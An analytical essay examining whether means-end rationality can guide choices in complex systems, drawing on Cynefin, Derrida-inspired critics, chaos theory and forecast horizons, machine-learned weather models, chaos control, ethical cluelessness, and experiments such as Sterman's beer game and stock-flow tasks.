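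Kurtz and Snowden also retell a story in which a group of marines visited the New York Mercantile Exchange in 1995 and lost to the traders on trading simulators. This surprised nobody, but the traders later visited the marines' base and beat them at war games too. The story is supposed to show that traders spot patterns and intervene in them, whereas the marines had learned to collect and analyse data before making a rational decision. If so, the traders had the better method for winning war games, and the marines should have used it according to the principle of instrumental rationality.

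Cynefin is weak as a theory. Kurtz and Snowden say that its value lies less in "logical arguments or empirical verifications" than in its effect on the people who use it. They offer anecdotes, and their claim that the framework is useful rests largely on their own consulting work. A proper test would give the framework to some teams and not to others, then compare how well their decisions turned out. It would also check whether different people put the same situation in the same domain. They may well not, because Kurtz and Snowden report that people pull an important issue towards the domain that suits them, with experts wanting more research and people who like stability wanting rules.

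They also report that the domains confuse people by mixing two kinds of distinction. "Known" and "knowable" differ in what people have found out, while "complex" and "chaotic" differ in how the parts interact. They answer that the mixture is deliberate, because they care most about how people make sense of situations. This is a reasonable answer for a consultant, but it means we can't learn much from Cynefin about what causes in complex systems are like.

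Kurtz and Snowden's classification places systems thinking, which is largely the study of feedback, on the ordered side, among the knowable cases. They evidently don't think that feedback loops alone make planning fail. Their complex domain differs from the ordered ones because its relationships between cause and effect do not repeat.

### The argument, premise by premise

The critics differ in their concerns and seldom set out their reasoning step by step, but their common argument seems to be this:

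1. To follow the principle of instrumental rationality, an agent must know which available act would best bring about her end.
2. An agent can know this only where causes are linear.
3. In complex systems, causes are not linear.
4. So the principle cannot guide action in complex systems.

The first premise is too strong, since the coherence version of the principle requires no knowledge of causes and the expected utility version requires only probabilities. The critics can easily repair it by claiming only that an agent needs some evidence in favour of one act over the others, which is true of both the effectiveness and expected utility versions.

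The word "linear" causes more trouble, because it can stand for any of four properties.

| Property | Can an agent choose means without it? | Do complex systems lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Yes: a doctor can compare doses whose effects follow no straight line | Usually |
| One-way order | Yes: a thermostat is a loop and heats the room predictably | Yes, since feedback is a condition of complexity |
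| Separability | Yes: a doctor can learn what two drugs do together | Usually |
| Repeatability | Hardly, since she would have nothing to learn from | To very different degrees |

Choosing means requires repeatability, and many complex systems are repeatable enough. It doesn't require proportionality, one-way order or separability, which complex systems tend to lack. The argument therefore looks sound only if "linear" means "repeatable" in the second premise and something else in the third. If the word keeps one meaning throughout, one of the two premises is false or at least doubtful.

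The critics could fix the meaning as "repeatable" and defend the third premise with two arguments. Juarrero argues that complex systems have histories, so no situation ever recurs. The other argument follows from Derrida's view of language: whether two situations are of the same kind depends on how we describe them, and no description is final. Both arguments are right about exact repetition, but choosing means doesn't require it. Juarrero mentions that a snowflake's structure records the conditions in which it formed. Nobody can predict that structure, but a road crew can predict what salt will do to the snow. Similarly, nobody could predict that Nora would walk out, but she could predict that the door would shut when she slammed it. Nor does a description have to be final. The council can define the rush hour as seven to nine and change the definition if it works badly.

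Repeatability also comes in degrees. Suppose a road charge shortened journeys by two to eight minutes in other cities, and retiming the traffic lights saved one minute at most. The results varied between cities, but the council still has a good reason to prefer the charge if the two measures cost about the same. If the charge had saved eight minutes in some cities and added eight in others, and nobody knew why, these cases would be little help to the council.

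Kurtz and Snowden make the more careful point that patterns in a complex system may repeat for a while, but nobody can be sure they will continue. That is true, and it is a reason to keep checking whether they still hold.

Cilliers's point about models suggests a better argument than the four-step one. If small omissions can have large effects, an agent may get even the ranking of her options wrong, however carefully she has studied past cases. How serious this is depends on how fast errors grow and how far ahead she has to look. A pedestrian needs a forecast for the next ten seconds or so, while a council building a road needs one for decades. This argument can show that some forecasts are worthless, but it has to be made separately for each kind of system and decision.

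### What would follow if the argument worked

The argument doesn't support the critics' conclusion if it means that the principle is false of complex systems, so that an agent in one may rationally take means that are worse on her evidence. The rule that judges should acquit the innocent isn't false because judges can't always tell who is innocent. To refute the principle, a critic would need a case in which someone can rationally choose one act despite having good evidence that another is better, all things considered, rather than a case in which she has no evidence.

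A more plausible conclusion is that the principle is valid but gives no guidance. Woermann and Cilliers seem to mean something like this when they say that calculation never determines a decision. But the principle gives no guidance only if the agent has no reason to prefer one option to another, which is rare. Even if the council knew nothing about how its measures would affect journey times, it would still know roughly what they cost. It could choose the cheapest, or try one on a single street first.

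The argument supports only the most modest conclusion, that the means-end principle gives partial guidance. The principle rules out some options, favours others, and sometimes leaves several with too little evidence to choose between them. This is close to Kurtz and Snowden's position, since they keep best practice for the known domain and expert analysis for the knowable one.

### The leap and the provisional imperative

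Critical complexity also takes its alternative to calculation from Derrida. In a passage that Preiser quotes, Derrida says that an agent should first find out as well as she can where her choices lead. But between this knowledge and the choice there is "an infinite abyss", which she can cross only by a leap. If she already knew what to do, there would be nothing left to decide. Van der Merwe calls this view radical voluntarism. The school sees the leap as a source of both freedom and responsibility, since an agent who leaps can't blame a rule for the outcome. Preiser thinks ethics begins with this leap. She thinks a code of conduct or a best-practice manual is enough where we know which strategies lead to which results.

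The leap comes with a norm of its own. Woermann and Cilliers (2012), in *The ethics of complexity and the complexity of ethics*, call it the "provisional imperative". Like Kant's categorical imperative, it has no specific content, but they don't expect it to yield universal principles. It asks the agent to be guided by it and, at the same time, to remember that every imperative excludes something. Preiser lists the four requirements that Cilliers worked out, which in slightly simpler words are these:

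- Justify your acts only in ways that leave you free to revise the justification.
- Choose only what keeps further choice possible.
- Respect difference, even when your act reduces it.
- Act only in ways that allow the interactions within the system to flourish, both those that constrain its parts and those that enable them.

The provisional imperative is supposed to replace instrumental calculation, but it seems to require some. To keep further choice possible, the council has to predict which of its measures it could later undo. It can change the traffic lights back overnight, but it can't easily rebuild the houses it demolished for a new lane. Keeping choice open is then the council's end, and it chooses means to that end in the usual way. If complexity made prediction impossible, nobody could follow the imperative either.

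Taken strictly, the imperative is also a poor guide. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg closes off an option for good, but if she waits, her patient may soon die and have no options left. She needs to weigh the choices the operation would take away against those it would save, and she can do this only by estimating its effects.

Van der Merwe has a further objection to provisional norms. If every ethical norm depends on its context, the school can say only that things are "as if" apartheid was unjust, which he finds far too weak. Being provisional is less of a drawback for norms about choosing means. A doctor can follow the dose on her printed card without reservation today and still abandon it if next year's trials contradict it.

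### Van der Merwe's case against the leap

Van der Merwe mainly objects that the school presents a false dichotomy. It describes rationality as Descartes did, as an infallible guide that anyone can consult. It then argues that a complex world offers no such guide and concludes that only a leap remains. This ignores the options between these, such as fallible estimates and the rules of thumb on which Van der Merwe builds his own account. It is also unclear who holds the Cartesian view. Cilliers names Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Jürgen Habermas as thinkers who reduce complex systems such as language to formal rules, but one can believe in such rules without thinking that they make decisions infallible. Decision theorists don't hold the Cartesian view either, since they work with probabilities.

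The school could answer that it doesn't choose between reason and the leap. Woermann recommends an "aporetic" logic, in which one thinks a concept and its opposite together. Van der Merwe doubts that anybody can do this. A colleague of his asks her logic students to think of a square circle. The one or two who claim to have managed it turn out to be picturing a square on top of a circle, or switching between the two. The anecdote isn't conclusive, since people can take both sides of a contradiction seriously without picturing them at once. But the school would still have to explain how doing so helps anyone decide whether to widen the road.

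Van der Merwe also argues that a leap would make everyday success inexplicable. On the day he wrote this, he got out of bed, went to work and resumed his paper without any ordeal of undecidability. If nothing guided such choices, he says, people would behave erratically, and mostly they don't. He and Broadbent roughly estimate how often people succeed at crossing roads in South Africa, where road deaths are unusually common. They use a figure of 5,339 pedestrian deaths. If each of the country's 60 million inhabitants crossed a road only once a year, there would be about 11,000 crossings for every death, or about four million at one crossing a day.

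These numbers show that people cross roads reliably, but they don't show that councils can redesign roads reliably. Van der Merwe and Broadbent allow that a decision may involve something like a leap when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, as in a divorce or the choice of a career. Most decisions don't combine the two. A small bet on whether it will rain in the next hour is uncertain, but too little is at stake for anyone to agonise over it. A pedestrian who crosses at a green light risks her life, but she is almost certain of the outcome.

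The school can reply that its argument was never about these easy cases. Derrida reserves the word "decision" for situations where one doesn't know what to do, so a pedestrian at a green light has nothing to decide and needs no leap. Van der Merwe thinks post-structuralists can't say this, because they hold that all firm distinctions break down, including the one between cases for calculation and cases for a leap. Yet he grants that they can draw distinctions provisionally, and a provisional distinction is enough for this reply. Such a distinction also fits the modesty that Cilliers recommended. *Modesty is a Virtue*, a tribute to him in Theory, Culture & Society, argues that modesty about our knowledge still allows "clear and testable assertions" about complex phenomena.

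This reply weakens the argument, however. If people can calculate in familiar cases and test their claims about complex systems, complexity doesn't defeat means-end reasoning in general. The leap is appropriate only where the evidence runs out, and that also happens in simple systems such as a coin toss, where no one can work out which side to call.

Even in these cases, it is hard to say what the leap contributes. Derrida wants the agent to gather as much knowledge as she can and then leap "irrespective of what you know". If her knowledge affects which way she leaps, she is making an ordinary, fallible judgement about what to do, and if it doesn't, she need not have gathered it.

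## Choosing means when small errors grow

The faster small errors grow, the sooner an agent's evidence stops being useful for prediction. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather, so he typed in numbers from an earlier printout and ran the program again. The new results followed the old ones for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so Lorenz had entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. Nothing in the program was random, so the divergence came from this difference of one part in four thousand. In 1963 he described the same behaviour in a system of only three equations.

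Chaos is this sensitivity to starting conditions in a system that follows fixed rules and stays within bounds. Without bounds, an error can grow in step with the quantity. The rule x → 2x, for example, doubles every error but also doubles x, so an error of 1 per cent remains 1 per cent. In a chaotic system, the quantity stays within bounds while the error grows, until the error is as large as the quantity itself and the effect is far out of proportion to its cause.

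### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a small error grows. An initial error e₀ becomes roughly e₀ × exp(λt) after a time t. If a decision can tolerate an error of size a, the forecast is good enough until

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(a/e₀)

This T is the prediction horizon. The formula holds only while the error is still small compared with the system's normal range.

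In the rule x → 4x(1 − x) from the first section, x is a population as a fraction of its possible maximum. One step multiplies a small error by the size of 4 − 8x, so the error more than triples around x = 0.1 and almost vanishes around x = 0.5. Substituting x = sin²θ gives the average. The next value is then 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²2θ, so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Errors in x therefore double at each step on average, and λ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

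Suppose a biologist knows a population to within a millionth of its maximum and can tolerate an error of a tenth of the maximum. The error has to grow 100,000 times, which takes 16.6 doublings, so at one doubling per generation her forecast lasts about 17 generations. Counting a thousand times more accurately adds only about 10 generations, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If errors grew linearly, the same improvement would make her forecast last a thousand times longer. A colleague whose decision requires an error below a thousandth of the maximum gets about 10 generations from the original count, so how long a forecast lasts depends on the decision as well as on the system.

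### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, whose early atmospheric model showed errors doubling every five days.

In 1969 Lorenz raised the worse possibility that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, because a mistake about one thundercloud spreads within hours, while a mistake about a whole storm system takes days. The exponent then has no fixed value, and the forecast horizon may have an upper limit. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement added four days to the forecast, the second added two, the third added one, and each later gain was half the one before. Meteorologists could then never gain more than eight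 days, however much they improved their instruments. Some meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the steady exponential growth in Lorenz's three equations.

Vonich and Hakim collect several later estimates, to which one can add their own.

| Horizon | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|
| About 15 days in the middle latitudes | Supposing that today's starting errors were ten times smaller |
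| About 17 days in the middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics | Running a detailed physical model twice from nearly identical starts |
| Up to about 23 days | Averaging many forecasts, which removes some of the random error |
| 27.5 days | Adjusting the starting state to fit weather that had already happened |

For the last figure, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from past weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. The longest forecasts, from 61 starting times, remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

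Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation for the forecasts is that large-scale weather is at least this predictable. But the adjusted starting conditions may partly compensate for errors in GraphCast rather than describe the air more accurately. When they ran a different network, Pangu-Weather, from the same conditions, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the improvement was therefore real, but much of it was specific to GraphCast.

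Networks of this kind now rival or beat physical models at forecasts of up to about ten days, but they don't reproduce the fast early growth of tiny errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both facts to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything. Errors in the slow variables also grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

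The same researchers found that the version of Pangu-Weather that runs in one-day steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that runs in one-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its own errors more chances to build up.

Cilliers warned that a modeller can't know which omissions are harmless. That is still true, but here leaving out detail improved the forecasts, because the networks learned the average influence of the small motions without carrying over their errors. But such networks have trouble forecasting extremes that never occurred in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing detail may be part of the reason.

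### Averages and patterns

The biologist's population suggests that people can rationally choose means in a system whose future they can't predict. After 17 generations she has no idea whether the population is large or small. But from almost any start, the rule keeps x above 0.9 about one fifth of the time, and the long-run average is exactly 0.5. If a farmer loses £1,000 worth of crops in each generation when x is above 0.9, it is worth paying up to about £200 a generation for full protection, even without knowing which generations will be bad.

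Weather services apply the same idea through ensemble forecasting. They run many forecasts, from slightly different starting states or with small random changes along the way, and treat the share of runs in which something happens as its probability. Suppose 15 of 50 runs show ice on the roads tomorrow. Gritting the roads costs a council £20,000 and would prevent £100,000 worth of accidents if ice formed. The expected saving is 0.3 × £100,000 = £30,000, so the council should grit the roads even though ice will probably not form.

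This works only if the spread among the runs matches the real uncertainty. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four machine-learned ensembles with a physical one of the same size, using winds in the middle of the atmosphere. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the spread grew realistically in all of them. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS, one of the four, began with less than a tenth of the physical model's spread and never caught up. A council that relied on too narrow an ensemble might see ice in none of the 50 runs and wrongly keep its lorries at the depot. The comparison covered only five days from a single starting date and did not directly examine ice.

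The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar point about societies. He held that the study of complex phenomena can aim at an explanation "not of the individual events but merely of the appearance of certain patterns or ...", as quoted in Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*. For example, an economist may predict that a price ceiling far below what buyers would pay will cause queues, but not who will stand in them. A government that wants to avoid queues can use this prediction.

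Hayek ruled out precise predictions because he thought economists could never collect all the facts they require, not because of chaos. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls this the data problem and finds a second one in Hayek's method: the theory may be too incomplete to yield a full explanation even with all the data. Both problems make predictions vaguer and so harder to refute. Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are still testable, which is right as long as they exclude something. "Prices will fluctuate" excludes almost nothing, while the prediction about queues fails if the shops stay full.

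Hayek's own use of the idea shows that it doesn't rule out judging means by their expected effects. In his Nobel lecture, he attacked the theory that governments can permanently secure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He admitted that strong quantitative evidence supported the theory, but he thought it was false and that acting on it would be very harmful.

### Planning within the horizon

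An agent can also plan only as far ahead as it can forecast. A ship's captain leaving port on a three-week ocean crossing can't know what the weather will be at the end of the voyage. She can choose a course for the next few days, then choose again when a new forecast arrives. The voyage is longer than the period each forecast covers, but no single choice depends on details of the weather beyond that period. Morin's "strategy", in which the agent revises scenarios as new information comes in, works the same way.

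Replanning helps only if later choices remain open. A captain must decide in port whether to carry enough fuel for a detour, before she knows whether she will meet a storm, so she has to rely on averages, such as how often ships on that route meet storms in that month. The council faces the same kind of choice with its new road, which will last for decades. It needs to know roughly how busy a typical Tuesday will be in twenty years, not the traffic on a particular Tuesday, and chaos alone doesn't prevent it from estimating that.

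### Steering a chaotic system

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that uses a chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes to control it. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, cycles it would repeat forever if it landed on one exactly. It never does, so it comes near one cycle, drifts off and later comes near another. The method picks one of these cycles and keeps the system on it with tiny corrections.

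*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies the method to the rule x → 3.9x(1 − x), which is closely related to the biologist's rule. The method assumes that the controller can observe x at every step and can change the number 3.9 slightly.

1. Find the target. The simplest cycle is a single value that the rule sends to itself, x* = 2.9/3.9, or about 0.7436. It is unstable, because a small miss e becomes about −1.9e at the next step, so the population overshoots by more each time.
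2. Work out what a correction does. Near the target, adding a small amount d to 3.9 raises the next value by about 0.19d.
3. Wait. If the controller allows herself corrections of at most 0.05, she leaves the rule alone until x happens to come within about 0.005 of the target.
4. Choose d so that the two effects cancel: −1.9e + 0.19d = 0, which makes d about ten times e.
5. Observe the next value and correct again.

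Suppose x arrives at 0.745, which is 0.0014 above the target. Without a correction, it would land 0.0027 below the target on the next step. The controller instead raises the parameter from 3.9 to about 3.914 for one step, and x lands within 0.00002 of the target. After that, the corrections are tiny unless something disturbs the system.

For a system that moves continuously, such as a pendulum or a fluid, the controller first chooses a surface, called a Poincaré section, and observes the system only when it crosses that surface. This turns a smooth path into a series of separate points. A cycle crosses the surface at the same point or points each time, so she can apply the same steps.

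Chaos helps the controller in two ways. The system eventually comes near the target on its own, and a tiny push there greatly changes where it goes afterwards. By contrast, *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a small push to a system already in a stable cycle changes that cycle only slightly. The controller can also switch a chaotic system from one cycle to another without large forces, if she is willing to wait.

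The method requires predicting only one step ahead, because the controller observes the result and corrects the error before it grows. While the control works, she also knows roughly where the system will be in a thousand steps. Someone who acts on a system can therefore make it predictable even if it would be unpredictable without control.

But the method requires the system to behave quite repeatably. The controller has to know where the cycle lies, how fast the system leaves it and how it responds to a correction. She can estimate these from past observations without knowing the system's equations, but only if those equations stay the same. She also needs prompt and accurate observations, since noise can throw the system off its cycle and force her to wait for it to return. The wait varies, although *The Control of Dynamical Systems* mentions "targeting", which shortens it by steering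 the system towards the cycle. *Fuzzy Control of Chaos* describes a simpler variant of the method that needs only one measured variable. Her goal must also be one of the cycles that the system already contains.

A laboratory circuit can meet these conditions, but an economy seldom does, because its statistics arrive months late and people change their habits when someone tries to influence them. The method shows that systems sensitive to small errors can sometimes be controlled, but it is of little practical help in managing an economy.

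### Effects that outlast every forecast

The problem also arises in ethics, because an act can have effects centuries later. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit named Richard who raids a village in southern Germany in about 100 BC. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Shiller quotes the story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* and reconstructs the reasoning behind it. Acts that change who is born have consequences that multiply, because different people have different children and influence everyone around them. The foreseeable effects are tiny compared with the rest.

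Lenman's target was consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If all actual consequences count, nobody can tell which acts are right. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, this would mean we couldn't tell whether even Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was wrong, which is absurd. The problem is less serious for an agent with a more limited end. If a council wants its buses to shorten journeys within ten years, the possibility that they will somehow lead to a dictator in the year 3000 is no evidence that they are a poor means to that end. But if the council also cares about everyone its acts will ever affect, it faces the same problem as the consequentialist.

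Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the remote effects of an action don't fade away. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, she slightly delays other people, who delay others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then an effect of her stopping to help.

Remote effects do not actually cancel out. Suppose an act has one foreseeable benefit worth 1 and 10,000 independent remote effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. The average size of their total, ignoring its sign, is about 80, so the act is only slightly more likely than not to turn out better than doing nothing. This average grows with the square root of the number of effects, so the foreseeable benefit matters even less when there are more of them.

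The remote effects do cancel in expectation, however, because gains and losses are equally likely. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The act as a whole therefore has an expected value of 1, and an agent who maximises expected value should help, although she has almost no idea whether helping will make history go better.

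Lenman objects that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give "red" a probability of one half by treating the possibilities as red and not red, or a much smaller one by counting each colour separately. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks that some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics and everyday reasoning about coins depend on one. Nobody has yet stated exactly what the restrictions are. They hardly matter in the case of the old lady, since each story about helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping her.

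Shiller offers a different reply, which depends on genuine chance in nature. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, the card's starting position doesn't affect the chances of the next draw. Similarly, so many chance events may have occurred in the centuries between Richard and Hitler that sparing Angie made little difference to the chance of a tyrant like him. This is plausible if history contains enough chance, but physicists haven't settled whether nature contains any. The biologist's population suggests that something similar can happen without chance. If she moves one animal, the later numbers will be completely different, but the population will still be above 0.9 about a fifth of the time.

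Greaves thinks the difficult cases are those in which remote effects have a direction but nobody knows which. For example, a charity hands out bed nets against malaria and saves children's lives. This also changes the size of the population for decades, with effects that may be larger than the direct benefit. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these arguments aren't mirror images, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify giving them equal weight. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects this division into simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is even worse than Greaves believes.

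A donor in this position might have to work with a set of probability assignments, each of which fits her evidence. On the most permissive rule that Greaves considers, an act is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. If donating does better on some assignments and keeping the money does better on others, both are acceptable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that a rule of this kind conflicts with many of the rankings of causes used by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money.

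The donor could know the present state of the world to a thousand more decimal places and still not know whether a larger population would be good or bad, so this difficulty doesn't come from sensitivity to small errors. A council faces the same kind of doubt on a smaller scale when a new railway station might take cars off the road or attract thousands of new residents who drive. Counting today's cars more exactly won't show which effect will be larger.

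## Choosing means when effects are delayed and feed back

A new railway station might take drivers off the road within weeks, while the residents it attracts would arrive over several years. If the council counts cars after six months, it will probably see an improvement, but the quieter roads may persuade more people to move in, and their cars could add to traffic again. Traffic and the number of residents therefore affect each other, and the delay makes this easy to miss.

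A feedback loop alone is easy to include in a forecast. Suppose a new lane would save each driver six minutes if nobody changed their habits, but each minute saved attracts enough traffic to add half a minute back. The final saving s satisfies s = 6 − 0.5s, so s = 4 minutes. This loop damps the change, but an amplifying loop is just as easy to calculate. If 100 passengers stop using a bus service, and every two passengers lost lead to cuts that drive away one more, the operator loses 100 + 50 + 25 + …, a total of 200. If each passenger lost led to the loss of more than one other, the losses would grow until the service closed.

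### A tank and a late reading

Delays do the most harm when the loop contains a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the water in a tank or the money in an account. Flows are the rates at which the quantity enters and leaves the stock. Over any period, the stock changes by the total inflow minus the total outflow, so it can keep rising while its inflow falls, as long as more comes in than goes out.

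Imagine a caretaker who has to keep the water in a tank at a certain level. Every morning she adds or drains enough to close the whole gap, but her reading of the level is two days old. Let e be the level minus the target, in centimetres, and k the fraction of the gap she corrects. Then

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t − 2)

The tank has stood at 10 centimetres below the target for some days when she begins.

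| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction (k = 1) | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| One fifth (k = 0.2) | −10 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

If she corrects the whole gap each day, the tank reaches its target level on day 1. But her reading still shows it 10 centimetres too low, so she adds another 10 that day and again on day 2. By the time her reading shows the tank at the target, the level is 20 centimetres too high, and the swings keep growing. If she corrects only a fifth of the gap each day, the level overshoots by less than half a centimetre and then settles.

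The equation is linear in the strict sense, so if the tank starts 20 centimetres too low instead of 10, every number in the table doubles. It also gives the same result every time. The trouble comes entirely from combining the loop, the delay and strong correction. Without the delay, full correction would put the level right in one step. With a delay of one day, full correction would make the level swing for ever between 10 centimetres below target and 10 above. With two days, correcting more than about 0.62 of the gap makes the swings grow.

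The caretaker could also keep the full correction and write down what she has added since the reading. On day 1 she would see from her note that she had already added 10 centimetres, and she would leave the tap alone.

### The beer game

People often fail to keep such a note. Sterman tested this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal version 1989) with the Beer Distribution Game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, one each. Every week, each player fills incoming orders and orders beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. An order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. The players may not confer, and each puts a dollar into a pot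 for the team with the lowest costs.

Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, but only the retailer sees these orders.

Sterman collected records of 48 games with 192 players, but kept only 11 games with 44 players because the other records contained too many bookkeeping errors. The players were MIT students and business executives. Teams that performed worst also tended to keep the worst records, so the remaining sample slightly overstates how well the players did. Even so, the average team incurred costs of $2,028, while a simple ordering rule would have cost $204.

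Orders grew as they moved up the supply chain. The average peak was 15 cases a week for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories, though customers never ordered more than eight. Players ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much.

The rule that Sterman used to describe their behaviour is

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

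where α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week and β is the share of the beer on order that she takes into account. The best-fitting values explained 71 per cent of the variation in orders for the average player. The average β was only 0.34, and just five of the 44 players took account of more than two thirds of what they had ordered. Sterman compares a β of zero to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

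One factory manager ignored the beer already on its way and tried to close 65 per cent of the gap every week. Her orders rose from 4 cases to 50, and she later had 69 cases in stock and hardly any buyers. Another factory manager, who counted everything on order and closed 35 per cent of the gap, faced a distributor whose orders also reached 50. Her own orders swung less than the distributor's, so she reduced the swings in the chain.

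After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what the customers had done. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. They blamed the customers for their losses, and many thought better demand forecasts would have prevented the losses. But a perfect forecast would not have helped a manager who forgot what she had already ordered. Sterman calls such explanations "open-loop" because they attribute events to outside causes when the players' own orders caused them.

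The tenfold difference in cost somewhat exaggerates the players' failings. Sterman found the benchmark by simulating the game with many settings of his rule and keeping the one with the lowest cost. The rule used only information that the players had each week, but he chose its settings knowing the actual demand. The best version never revises its forecast of incoming orders, which works when demand jumps once but would leave everyone short of beer if demand kept growing. The benchmark also assumes that all four positions follow the rule, whereas a real player has three erratic partners. Neglecting the beer on order was still a mistake, since every player had a record of her own orders in front of her.

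People also make this mistake when they act alone. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, participants each made investment decisions in a simulated economy, with full information and no time limit. The same kind of rule explained 85 per cent of the variation in their decisions, and they too neglected what they had already set in motion.

Real managers have more time and better records than the game's players, and Sterman does not believe they would forget their own orders. He suspects a similar problem in whole markets. When office rents are high, for example, each developer may know what she is building but not what her competitors have planned. Between 1947 and 1987, American production of materials fluctuated more around its trend than production of consumer goods, with standard deviations of 10 and 6.2 per cent respectively. This resembles the growing orders in the game, although other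 causes could produce the same pattern.

### Misjudging how things accumulate

The beer game's complexity might have overwhelmed its players. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) used a simpler task with no feedback loop, delay or other players. They gave 173 graduate students, mostly at MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all the students could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

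The first of these two questions requires no arithmetic. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered afterwards, so the store was fullest at minute 13. But 29 per cent of the students chose minute 8, when it was filling fastest. This is like saying a bath is fullest when the tap is running hardest. Cronin and his co-authors call the error the correlation heuristic: people expect a stock to follow the same pattern as its flows.

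They then tried to make the error go away.

| Change to the task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer numbers, shown as lines, bars, a table or text | 271 graduate students | No clear improvement on the questions about the stock |
| A bathtub or two cars instead of a store | 47 undergraduates | No significant difference |
| Permission to leave early once all answers were right | 69 undergraduates, 32 of them with this incentive | No better at the first attempt |
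| A very easy practice task first | 37 undergraduates | Somewhat better, but still mostly wrong |

The second of these tests had only 13 to 18 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the practice task, ten people enter a store that starts empty and five leave every minute, and participants had to write down how many were inside after each of five minutes. Almost half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

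In a final experiment, 282 graduate students graphed the number of people in the store instead of picking a minute. Slightly more than half drew the correct shape, and 71 per cent of the incorrect graphs had the shape of a flow.

Such errors can make an ineffective means look effective. Cronin and colleagues note that people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. If emissions had been cut by a third, the atmospheric concentration would still have risen. Someone who expects the concentration to rise and fall with emissions will think a modest cut is enough to stabilise it.

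### Simulated towns and what their scores measure

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner instead gave people a great deal to manage. In one experiment, 48 people each governed Lohhausen, a simulated small town, for ten simulated years. In another, 12 people tried to improve life in Tanaland, a simulated region of East Africa. Many of the Tanaland players solved the immediate problem by improving medical care and the food supply. This let the population grow until, some years later, the harvests could no longer feed it and there was a famine.

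Dörner reported that intelligence test scores hardly predicted who would govern Lohhausen well. This result is hard to interpret because he had told the players only to look after the town's well-being. A player who ran up debts to create jobs might have been bad at choosing means, or might have cared more about jobs than the experimenter did. Other psychologists later used a simpler game about a tailor's shop and found that intelligence did predict success once players could see how the variables were connected. The beer game avoids the problem of an unclear goal, since its players are asked only to keep costs low and know exactly how the game measures them.

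A simulated world also contains only the feedback loops its designer put there. Someone who does badly in Tanaland has misjudged Dörner's equations, but further evidence is needed to show that she would misjudge a real region. The department-store task is less open to this objection, because a real store does fill up when more people enter than leave.

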